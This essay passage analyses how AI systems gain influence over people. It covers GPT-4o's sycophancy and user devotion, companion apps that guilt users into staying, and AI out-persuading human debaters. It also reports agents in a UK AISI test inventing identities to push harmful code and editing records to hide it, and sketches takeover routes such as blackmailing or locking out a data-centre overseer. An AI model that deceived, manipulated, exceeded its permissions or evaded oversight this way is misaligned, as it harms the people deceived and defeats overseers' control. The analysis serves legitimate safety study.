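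OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a model by scoring its responses to prompts and adjusting it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

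A small preference among users can have a large effect over many rounds of training. Suppose a model gives flattering answers 10 percent of the time and frank ones the rest of the time. Users approve of 60 percent of the flattering answers and 50 percent of the frank ones, and each round of training multiplies the share of each kind in proportion to its approval rate. The ratio of flattering to frank answers then grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, and after 20 rounds 81 percent of the answers are flattering. This can happen without the model wanting to be liked or any user asking for flattery.

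OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback, and it later called the release the wrong decision.

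An update that lasted only a few days can't explain affection that had built up over more than a year. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* says that the version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic, and that GPT-4o was particularly prone to sycophancy. A model that agrees with people and takes their side plausibly wins their affection too, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that it does. Users may also have grown fond of GPT-4o for better reasons, such as its patience or its grasp of what they meant.

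Other developers have the same problem to some degree. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. An automatic classifier judged the conversations, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, Claude was sycophantic most often in some of the conversations where people are likely to feel most vulnerable.

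Developers' decisions about which models to keep can have a similar effect. Altman said that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support GPT-4o. If a company follows this rule for every model, those that people are attached to will stay in service longer than those they merely find useful. The company may also copy the qualities that users missed, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer. Over several generations, models could become better at inspiring loyalty even if no human or AI intended this.

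### Apps that don't want people to leave

Some products appeal to people's feelings more directly. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied apps that offer friendship or romance with an AI character. They focused on the moment when a user says goodbye, because the app can then infer that the user is about to leave. In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

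The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion and said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand. In 37.4 percent of the replies from five of the apps, the companion tried to keep the user there by emotional means. It said the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something still to tell, claimed to need the user or described grabbing him by the arm. The rates ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for mental wellbeing, never did this.

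These results show how common the replies were under test conditions, but not where they came from. De Freitas and colleagues point out that most of the companies earn more when people stay longer. The companies may have designed the replies to keep people there. But the language model behind a character may also have learned them from fiction and romantic quarrels in its training text, or from the approval of earlier users. Flourish had no such replies, so a companion app can at least work without them.

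To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each participant one of six replies to the goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it begged them not to leave, saying it existed only for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

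People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In the continued conversations that the researchers read, about three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the hint of one more message worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

The experiment shows that a well-chosen sentence can delay people's departure even when they feel little for the speaker, but staying for an extra minute falls far short of loyalty. Its finding about guilt comes from people who had known the companion for fifteen minutes, so it is weak evidence about someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

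### How many people become dependent

Platformer's *These founders realized their bot was unsafe* summarises OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies of longer use, which found that most people form no emotional relationship with ChatGPT. Among the minority who do, heavy use is associated with loneliness, less contact with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

This correlation doesn't show whether the chatbot made people lonely. Lonely people may simply use it more, or loneliness and use may reinforce each other. De Freitas and others had earlier found that talking to an AI companion could relieve loneliness. The two findings are compatible, because a person may feel better after each conversation and still see less of their friends over the months.

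Time also seems to matter more than the experiment with short chats suggests. In a 12-week study that Wu describes, Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 chatbot users and found that relationships generally formed gradually, though people differed a great deal. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the finding fits the GPT-4o campaign, in which people often wrote about their history with the model.

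A model with a very large audience can have many devoted users even if they are a small share of the total. If only one in a thousand of 500 million weekly users became devoted to a model, it would have 500,000 supporters. If just 1,000 of them each wrote one letter to a legislature of 500 members, every member could receive two.

### Which sources of integrative power the evidence covers

Boulding traced integrative power to several motives, and the evidence is strongest for love. Many users called GPT-4o a friend, a partner or a home, but they may have cared about what it gave them rather than about the model itself. Only the latter would count as love by Rapoport's definition. One test would be to ask supporters whether they would be content if OpenAI kept GPT-4o running but let nobody talk to it. In Wu's sample, 42 percent of the posts that made a demand asked for access to the model.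 Only 12 percent raised questions of rights and welfare, and that category covers people as well as AI. Most supporters seem to have wanted something in return, though they may have cared about the model too.

There is some evidence of **respect**. OpenAI noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which suggests that they trusted its judgement. Respect could give an AI system more control than affection does, because people who take its advice change what they do. But these studies don't measure how often users followed the advice. Some of the professional users may also have depended on the model, in Emerson's sense, without particularly admiring it.

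The supporters developed a shared identity mainly with one another. "We are a family," one wrote when GPT-4o returned. About 11 percent of the posts Wu examined were mainly about organising the campaign. Of the posts that made a demand, 13 percent objected to how outsiders portrayed the model's users, for example as deluded. Posting declined only gradually after the model was withdrawn.

The evidence for **guilt** is weak, since guilt didn't explain why people stayed in the experiments on farewells. Yet more than half of those who answered the companion when it pleaded with them to stay did so politely, and some reassured it while insisting that they had to go. People evidently apply some of their ordinary manners to a machine, even after only fifteen minutes with it.

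The dispute about **legitimacy** mostly concerned OpenAI's. Lai found that 52 percent of posts with words such as "forced" also used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about a loss of choice. Only 31 posts were in the first group, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Expressions of grief were about equally common in both groups. These users denied that OpenAI had the right to decide for them, but that doesn't mean they accepted GPT-4o as an authority. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the kind of integrative power that Boulding thought threat and exchange depend on.

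### Why affection meets little resistance, and how it can fail

Unlike a blackmail victim, a person who is fond of a companion usually doesn't want a way out. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. Wu records that in November 2025 an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. If roon was right about its alignment, users were campaigning to keep a model with a safety problem. But remarks like the one about hoping it would die also gave them a reason to distrust anyone at the company who criticised the model.

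A developer may also be slow to intervene. The newspaper To Vima reports that GPT-4o helped drive OpenAI's growth, and a company has little commercial reason to discourage people from liking its product. The usual measurements don't help either, since users' approval looked like good news when OpenAI tested the April update, even though it was part of the problem.

This kind of support can still disappear quickly, because it depends on what people believe about the companion and its makers. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the six farewells each and asked whether they would stop using such an app. People were more inclined to quit when the manipulation was easy to recognise. On a 100-point scale, the average intention to quit was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the companion pleaded and 74 after it grabbed the user by the arm. It was only 43 after the hint of one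 more message, which had kept people longest.

Supporters of one model can also lose faith in it all at once, since they use the same system from the same company. Suppose a model has a million devoted users. If each has a 1 percent chance of becoming disillusioned in a given month, independently of the others, about 10,000 will turn away in the first month. Suppose instead there is a 1 percent chance each month that a leaked document convinces all of them that the company trained the model to exploit their loneliness. The average loss in the first month is the same, but the model would probably go many months without losing anyone, and then all million users would leave together with little warning.

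Changing a model can also break users' bond with it. Lai notes that when the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed. Users' loyalty doesn't automatically pass to a successor model, either. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

GPT-4o's most devoted users stood by it even after critics had called it dangerously sycophantic and doctors had linked it to psychotic delusions. In February 2026 the campaign to save it was at its height. The people who no longer accepted the model were outside the campaign, and included doctors, families who had gone to court and at least one member of OpenAI's staff. The campaigners could make the model's retirement unpopular, but they could not keep it running once OpenAI had decided to switch it off.

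## Persuasion, deception and direct action: cases that fit the scheme badly

People can also act for an AI system because it has given them reasons, which none of Boulding's three sentences covers. A neighbour who tells a driver that the bridge is closed changes the driver's route without threatening him, paying him or relying on his affection. Recent experiments suggest that AI systems are already better at this kind of influence than skilled people, at least in writing.

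### Arguments from a stranger

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 100-point scale, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell anyone whether their partner was a person or a machine.

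| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

These were strong opponents. The tournament had started with 1,154 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The typical canvasser had held some 10,000 such conversations at work. During the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They improved slightly, but the gain was too small to rule out chance.

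The AI's main advantage was speed. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did.

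In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had previously raised £824,297 for the charity, competed with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude talked to 1,528 people, so it raised about £325 extra for the charity.

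The sums were small, and participants had only just received the money as a windfall. The canvassers also could not use their voices or faces. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might do better in person, or with an audience that already knows and trusts them.

### What a gift shows about loyalty

Boulding treated gifts like these as the mark of integrative power. In a lecture, *The United States Grants Economy* (Boulding, 1969), he defined a grant as a one-way transfer, in which one person gives another something of value and gets nothing of value in return. He proposed the pattern of grants as "at least a first approximation" to a measure of integrative ties. If researchers could record who gave what to whom, clusters of giving would show which people felt they belonged together. He expected strong clusters within families and nations, and hardly any among scientists, who in his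 experience received grants but never gave them.

By this measure, Claude's conversations produced about three times as much integrative behaviour as the canvassers' did. But the money went to Save the Children, so the donations show at most a tie between the donors and the charity, or the children it helps. Claude received nothing that would show a tie to it.

A one-way transfer does not necessarily show a tie between giver and recipient. Boulding counted taxes as grants, although he also classed them as threats. He estimated that grants had grown from about 3 percent of American national output around 1910 to between 15 and 20 percent, mostly through government. *Taxation as a One-Way Transfer* objects that he put gifts made out of sympathy and tribute surrendered out of fear on a single continuum. This is a serious fault if grants are used to measure loyalty, because the measure can't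 distinguish loyalty from a successful threat.

Boulding's earlier *Notes on a Theory of Philanthropy* (1962) is more careful. He writes that a true gift comes from identifying with the recipient. People also give from vanity, because giving is fashionable, or because they expect a present back, as many do at Christmas. In the 1969 lecture he counted most donations to churches as exchange, since the members were paying for a building they would use themselves.

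Nobody forced the donors in the experiment or promised them anything in return, but they still could have given more without caring more about the children.

Suppose a woman would give up 10 pence to do a child £1 worth of good. If she believes that a donation of 50 pence does £2 worth of good, the result is worth 20 pence to her, so she keeps the money. If Claude convinces her that the same donation does £8 worth of good, the result is worth 80 pence to her, so she gives. Her benevolence is the same in both cases. Since Claude's instructions were to talk about what donations achieve, a change in belief is enough to explain the money it raised.

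Liking the persuader may have contributed. Participants rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, and gave it higher scores on every motive for giving that the researchers asked about. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. The experiment that slowed the AI down is more informative. Ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well people felt understood fell by only 7. The slower AI also seemed more human, yet it persuaded people less. That experiment tested policy opinions, so the result may not apply fully to donations.

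### What would count as loyalty

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. About four and a half months after their conversation, the people from the donation experiment received another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave. The effects on policy opinions lasted a little better. Among those who answered again, typically after ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

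The follow-up tested whether support for a cause lasted. To test for loyalty to the persuader, researchers would have to bring back the same AI under the same name and have it ask for something unrelated, without giving reasons. A second group would get the same request from an AI they had never met. If the familiar AI got more help, the difference would measure what the relationship added. The evidence would be stronger if people kept helping after learning that some of the AI's claims had been false, or when helping took time and money, as campaigning for GPT-4o did. Hackenburg and colleagues did not run this test, and their participants were talking to an anonymous, unfamiliar AI.

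Loyalty matters less if a single decision is enough to give an AI control. The overseer of the data centre could accept an agent's arguments, hand over the machines permanently and start to have doubts only days later. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the similar danger that AI systems with their own aims could persuade the people who audit them.

### Where persuasion belongs

Boulding's interpreters disagree about where persuasion belongs. Lloyd associates it with the market, which persuades people through incentives, and thinks Boulding wanted people to move beyond it to identification with one another. Alshamy and Coyne class it with integrative power. They write that nobody can beat or bribe another person into friendship, so we have to charm people with "subtle communication and persuasion".

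An earlier idea of Boulding's explains why persuasion can turn up in both places. *The Image* (1956) argues that what people do depends on their image of the world, which is everything they believe about it and their place in it. In Alshamy and Coyne's summary, the meaning of a message is the change it produces in that image. A threat has to make someone expect harm and an offer has to make her expect a benefit, so both depend on changing her beliefs. An argument also changes her beliefs, but the person making it need not promise her anything, and she need not care about him. Persuasion of this kind is therefore a separate way of getting people to act, and Boulding's three sentences leave it out.

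Persuasion often relies on integrative power, because people can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes and have to take most of them on trust. The participants were poor judges of whom to trust. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If a persuader is later disgraced, people who took the argument on trust have to evaluate it from scratch, while anyone who checked it can go on believing it.

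### The agents with invented identities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which supported the persuasion study, found in July 2026 that agents it was testing had tried to deceive real people. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a computer security challenge 122 times across seven models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions outside the test, directed at real people and organisations.

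AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. The Mythos actions occurred in nine runs, about a fifth of the 43 in which AISI used the model. That fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos would behave this way, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. That agent left public messages offering to work with others, and accounts that later agents found and used.

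In the worst episode, an agent tried to get an open-source project to accept harmful code. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of them to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. It also wrote directly to other people to win their help. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

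Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made an agent believe that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI can't say when the agent understood that the people were real. If it took them for characters in an exercise, the episode shows less about its willingness to deceive, although the maintainer faced the same pressure either way. The public account comes mostly from the organisation that ran the test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI declined interview requests. However, AISI plans an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

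An agent could make harmful code look safe by inventing several reviewers. Suppose an honest reviewer overlooks harmful code one time in five. Five reviewers working independently would all overlook it only once in 3,125 times (0.2⁵), so their approvals are excellent evidence that the code is safe. But if one agent controls all five accounts, the approvals are no evidence that the code is safe, and the maintainer can't tell this from the names.

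### Bluffs, false offers and false friends

The agent imitated integrative power by inventing contributors. Volunteers on such projects trust one another's word, and the agent tried to use that trust without having earned it. The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, by contrast, used only one name.

Deception can imitate any of the three kinds of power. An agent that wanted the data centre could bluff, telling the overseer that it had copied her private messages when it had not. Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that what influences a victim is violence that can still be withheld, or that the victim *believes* can be withheld. The agent could also promise her money from an empty account, or write to her posing as an old colleague who needs a favour.

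If a person gives in to an agent's lie, her motive is as real as if the agent had told the truth. She is afraid, or wants the money, or wants to help a friend. Boulding's three kinds of power therefore still describe why she acted, and deception doesn't need to be a fourth. But they don't capture how an agent with no secrets to reveal, no money and no friends can imitate all three with almost no resources.

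One way to tell deception from honest influence is to ask whether the person would still have agreed if she had known the truth. She would have ignored a threat she knew was a bluff, rejected an offer she knew was worthless, and refused a favour she knew her colleague had not written to ask for. Honest arguments and genuine threats both pass this test, so it detects deception but does not show whether the influence was otherwise acceptable.

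Deception works only while most of what it imitates is genuine. Suppose a customer pays $100 in advance for something worth $150 to her. The purchase makes sense only if the chance of delivery is above two thirds. If more than a third of sellers are frauds and she can't tell which, she should buy from none of them, and the honest sellers lose her business too. Similarly, if invented contributors became common in open-source projects, maintainers would have good reason to distrust every newcomer.

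### Trees, clay and machines

In the cases so far, the agent has always needed somebody's decision. Boulding also considered power over things, which can't be threatened, bribed or persuaded because they make no decisions. A person who wants to fell a tree has to use what Boulding called destructive power, and a potter has to use productive power to shape clay into a pot.

These examples, which Alshamy and Coyne cite from page 55 of the 1989 book, belong to Boulding's list of consequences. In these cases, that list does not match his list of behaviours at all. Cutting down a tree is destructive, but it involves no threat, because only someone who can give in can be threatened.

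The same gap appears among people. A robber who demands $100 at gunpoint leaves his victim a choice, though a terrible one, while a pickpocket takes the $100 without the victim choosing anything. Both leave the victim $100 below his baseline, but only the robber's conduct fits one of Boulding's sentences.

Schelling distinguishes between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". He calls the first brute force, and it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. It has to overcome whatever strength opposes it, but it doesn't depend on what the other side wants. Coercion depends on the victim's wants and fears, because it succeeds only if the victim prefers to comply.

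An AI agent that took over machines directly would be using force in Schelling's sense, even if it hurt nobody. If it found a way to run the data centre without the overseer's permission, it would not have to frighten her, pay her or win her affection, so none of the three sentences would describe what it had done. A measure such as POWER would still give this route the same score as blackmail if both were equally likely to succeed.

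The agent would then control people as well as machines, because whoever runs the machines decides what others can do with them. If it locked the engineers out of the building, the doors would keep them out whatever they thought of the agent. Boulding's sentences all concern people's reasons for acting, but the engineers would have no choice about whether to enter.

How far an agent could get by direct action depends on how much work still needs people. Schelling observes that force alone can accomplish only what "requires no collaboration". A policeman who has overpowered a suspect usually still makes him walk to the jail, using a hold that hurts if he resists. The agents in AISI's test could post and edit on their own, but one needed a maintainer's approval to get its code into the project, and at that point it turned to deception. An agent in control of a data centre would need technicians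 to replace broken parts and suppliers to keep the power on. It would have to threaten them, pay them, win their loyalty, persuade them or deceive them.

Boulding claims that an organisation can hardly carry on once it loses legitimacy. That is plausible for a government, which needs officials, soldiers and taxpayers, but it doesn't hold for whatever an agent can do through machines alone, which requires no one's acceptance. The same exception applies to the idea, from the study of nonviolent resistance, that rulers fall when people stop complying.

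Suppose a data centre needs thirty technicians. If most of them stop work, it will fail before long, so the agent has to keep most of them willing to work. If better robots cut the number to two, the agent has only two people to win over or replace. If the data centre needed no technicians, it would no longer be vulnerable to a refusal to work, and people who wanted it back would have to cut off its supplies or take it by force.

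## Control handed over gradually: a scenario for whole societies

Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people partly because of this need, and that AI could remove it even if no AI system attempts a takeover. They first circulated the argument in January 2025 under the title *Gradual Disempowerment*.

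### The argument

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote a government out or buy from a different shop. Kulveit and colleagues add that people have influence nobody designed, because institutions can't function without them. A factory owner who cares only about output still has to pay enough to attract workers, and a ruler who cares only about revenue does better if his subjects have something to tax.

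AI systems could gradually take over work, decisions, art and companionship. Firms that kept employing people would lose business to cheaper competitors that didn't. Once machines did the work, a factory owner would lose nothing if people nearby were ill or uneducated. People's deliberate influence would shrink too, since a person without wages has less to spend. AI systems may also pursue an institution's rewards more aggressively than people do. A clerk with a target for rejecting insurance claims will sometimes make an exception for a widow, but an AI system with the same target may not.

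The changes could then reinforce one another. Companies that earned most of their money from AI could pay for lobbying and advertising in its favour. A public used to AI making decisions might accept laws that handed it more of them, and those laws would enlarge the part of the economy that AI systems ran. Kulveit and colleagues think this could make people's loss of influence effectively irreversible. They count that as an existential catastrophe, even if people are still alive and well off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say in where civilisation is heading.

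The process could begin with people and AI systems working together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI models in practice, considers human-AI teams whose output reflects different values from the output of people working alone. If these teams were more efficient, they would still win business, and a growing share of important work would move away from what people value.

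States that live on oil revenue offer a partial precedent. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states have little incentive to look after citizens whose labour they don't need, and that a state living on taxes from AI would be in the same position. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments have spent a good deal of oil money on their citizens, who have little power to insist on it. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, kept both its welfare state and its elections. The comparison therefore supports the paper's advice to pass such taxes early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

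### The economy, culture and the state in Boulding's terms

The economic part of the scenario concerns exchange. By Emerson's rule, a worker has power over an employer only to the extent that the employer depends on her. If an AI system can do her job for less money, she can still refuse to work, but her refusal no longer hurts the employer. The employer simply stops offering her work, without threatening her, just as customers switch to a cheaper baker.

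Culture belongs mainly with integrative power, because people learn from it whom to respect and what to be loyal to. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can recognise economic and political losses, but that a cultural loss impairs their ability to notice it. If AI-made films, songs and friendships slowly changed what people cared about, they would judge the result by their new standards and might feel that they had lost nothing. GPT-4o's users protested because their companion vanished overnight. Had it changed a little each month for ten years, no single change might have been large enough to prompt a protest.

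The state's part is enforcement, which Boulding placed near the threat corner of his triangle. Governments have always needed people to carry out their threats. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can quietly leave a cruel law unenforced. Automated police could enforce a law that nearly everyone rejected, so the state would need less of the legitimacy that Boulding thought lasting threats require. The machines would take over threats that already exist in law, so they would not have to invent any to gain this role.

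This mapping is only approximate, since courts protect trade and governments also rely on loyalty. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. Its economic power is close to exchange, and its authoritative power is close to legitimacy. Epistemic and narrative power concern what people believe and the stories they live by. These two kinds describe AI's effect on culture better than Boulding's single category does, because they include persuasion. But the paper treats some AI systems as a new actor in society alongside people, enterprises and the state, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require such an actor. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose this without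 any AI gaining it.

### Why nobody has to choose the outcome

Suppose a town has ten firms, and each can save £5 million a year by replacing its staff with AI. Each time a firm does this, its former staff spend less, which lowers the yearly profits of all ten firms by £1 million. Replacing its staff therefore makes a firm £4 million better off, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten do it, each saves £5 million and loses £10 million, so every firm ends up £5 million worse off and the staff have lost their jobs.

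Each firm in this example makes a voluntary deal with an AI supplier that benefits both sides, so the deal passes Boulding's test for exchange. But only the parties to a deal have the veto he relied on. The rest of the town has no say, and nobody asks the firms whether they want all ten deals or none.

The International AI Safety Report (2025), which a large group of experts wrote for governments, calls this kind of outcome passive loss of control. People delegate important decisions to AI systems and stop supervising those systems effectively, because the decisions are too fast or complicated to follow or because people trust the systems. In active loss of control, the systems undermine people's control, for example by hiding what they are doing. An AI that blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced is taking a step towards active loss of control.

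*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and finds no single agent or defining event behind it. This makes it hard to detect with tests that look for a misbehaving model, since every model involved may be doing what its owner asked. The two kinds of loss can also combine, because an AI system can more easily deceive people who have stopped checking its work.

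### An organisation that can't take its decisions back

In this scenario, a housing association lets 20,000 homes and starts with 40 housing officers, who decide which repairs to make, who gets an empty flat and how much rent to charge. The association buys an AI agent to help them and gives the agent a little more to do each year. New officers learn the job from experienced ones, each of whom can train one newcomer a year.

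| Year | What the agent does | Officers left | Time needed to get back to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts repair orders for officers to approve | 40 | None |
| 2 | Orders small repairs by itself | 30 | 1 year |
| 3 | Ranks the waiting list and sets rents within limits | 20 | 1 year |
| 4 | Bargains with contractors and writes the board's reports | 10 | 2 years |
| 5 | Proposes the association's yearly targets | 5 | 3 years |
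| 6 | Does all the officers' work | 0 | Nobody left to train them |

Each step is reasonable when the board takes it. In the first year the officers change only one draft in a hundred, so checking small repairs looks like a waste of their time. Later, officers who retire seem too expensive to replace. The agent never asks for more authority, and the board keeps the legal right to cancel its contract throughout.

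Chin and colleagues list four things that anyone in control needs, and the association's hold on them weakens at different times. The first is the ability to set and revise goals, which the board still has on paper in year 5, though the agent now suggests them. The second is a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. After year 4, the board learns what is happening from the agent's own reports. The third is enough capacity to deal with obstacles, which the association loses when the officers go. The fourth is that the goals of the different parts fit together. If the board judges the agent by unpaid rent and repair times, the agent may neglect a lonely tenant whom an officer would have visited.

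*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It stresses that dependence on AI need not lead to this outcome. The association in year 6 could still hire officers from another landlord, but there would be nobody to hire if every landlord had made the same choices.

Staying able to reverse the handover might not cost much. If an officer costs £50,000 a year, keeping ten would cost £500,000 a year, or £25 per home. The association could then rebuild its staff in two years. A competitor that saved this money could charge slightly lower rents, but a regulator could remove that advantage by requiring every landlord to keep some trained officers. The danger is that nobody will budget for them, because the benefit appears only when something goes wrong.

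### How much work Anthropic delegates to Claude

Anthropic has published one of the few measures of how quickly delegation can grow. In September 2026 it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that the rating uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Claude leads a task (AL4) if it can do most of it from start to finish after a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large pieces under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

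Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that Anthropic built from internal records such as Slack messages, so the company was rating itself. AI research also suits AI systems unusually well, because most of it happens on computers and the people doing it are enthusiastic users, so the figure doesn't show that a quarter of office work elsewhere has gone the same way. It also measures how much Claude does, not whether Anthropic's staff could still do that work without it, which is what mattered to the housing association.

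Anthropic's supervision of these agents is also largely automatic. In August, about 30,000 of them were running on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the roughly one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, of which about 50 went to a person, according to Mint. No team of people could read everything that 30,000 agents do, so Anthropic has little choice but to automate most of the checking. As a result, people's knowledge of the agents depends heavily on other AI systems.

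### Would the owners stay in control?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts the economic part of the argument. If AI systems did all the work, wages would disappear, but people would still own the companies and machines and receive the profits, which truthful AI advisers could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies would push those wages down, and governments could tax the rest. He expects a small number of people to become very wealthy, which he considers a serious danger but different from all of humanity losing control. He guesses that if developers could reliably make AI do what people intend, humanity's loss of control would be about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

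Wiblin raised a similar objection in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud said it was "a great idea to try to set up these kinds of protections". Ownership would need protection because the right to own something lasts only while the state enforces it. People who live entirely on dividends can lose everything to a single change in the law and, unlike people with jobs, would have no wages from which to rebuild their savings.

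Defenders of the scenario add that money collected in someone's name isn't always under his control. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the King decides neither the taxes nor how the government spends them. The monarchy does show that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is a poor example of power lost through quiet delegation. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings had good reason to fear the same.

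### Would AI systems warn the people in charge?

Davidson also asks how the scenario could disempower the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, they would learn what was coming and want to stop it. There are few enough of them to reach an agreement, and since they deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish the others for breaking it. Similarly, the town's ten firms could agree to keep their staff, or the council could tax any firm that dismissed workers.

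One reply is that a government's AI systems might serve the institution rather than any person in it. Ministers would then approve decisions they could hardly influence, much as the association's board did. Davidson asks why ministers would let this happen instead of changing the systems' goals. But if the systems obeyed particular ministers, those ministers would no longer need the cooperation of officials and soldiers, and a democracy could turn into personal rule. A constitution could try to avoid both outcomes by dividing authority over the systems among parliament, courts and ministers, but that would bring back much of the slowness that made people want to delegate.

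People also have to want the truth. To make the best case for a scenario he doubts, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt their models for customers. Many people choose pleasant assistants that play down distant dangers, just as users approved of GPT-4o's flattery. They come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on aims that no person values. Those who insist on honest advice start fewer AI companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this version more convincing than he had expected. Honest advisers don't solve the problem if half the decision-makers ignore them, because an agreement to slow down needs nearly everyone to join.

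The scenario also assumes AI systems that are slightly out of line with what people want but don't try to seize power. Davidson suspects that this middle state wouldn't last. Millions of AI systems could work on the problem for years, and they would either correct the remaining faults or turn out to have been sabotaging the work, which would make them power-seeking. His argument is plausible for faults that someone can describe and test, but weaker where people disagree about what they want, because research can't settle whose wishes the systems should follow.

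### When is handing over a decision harmful?

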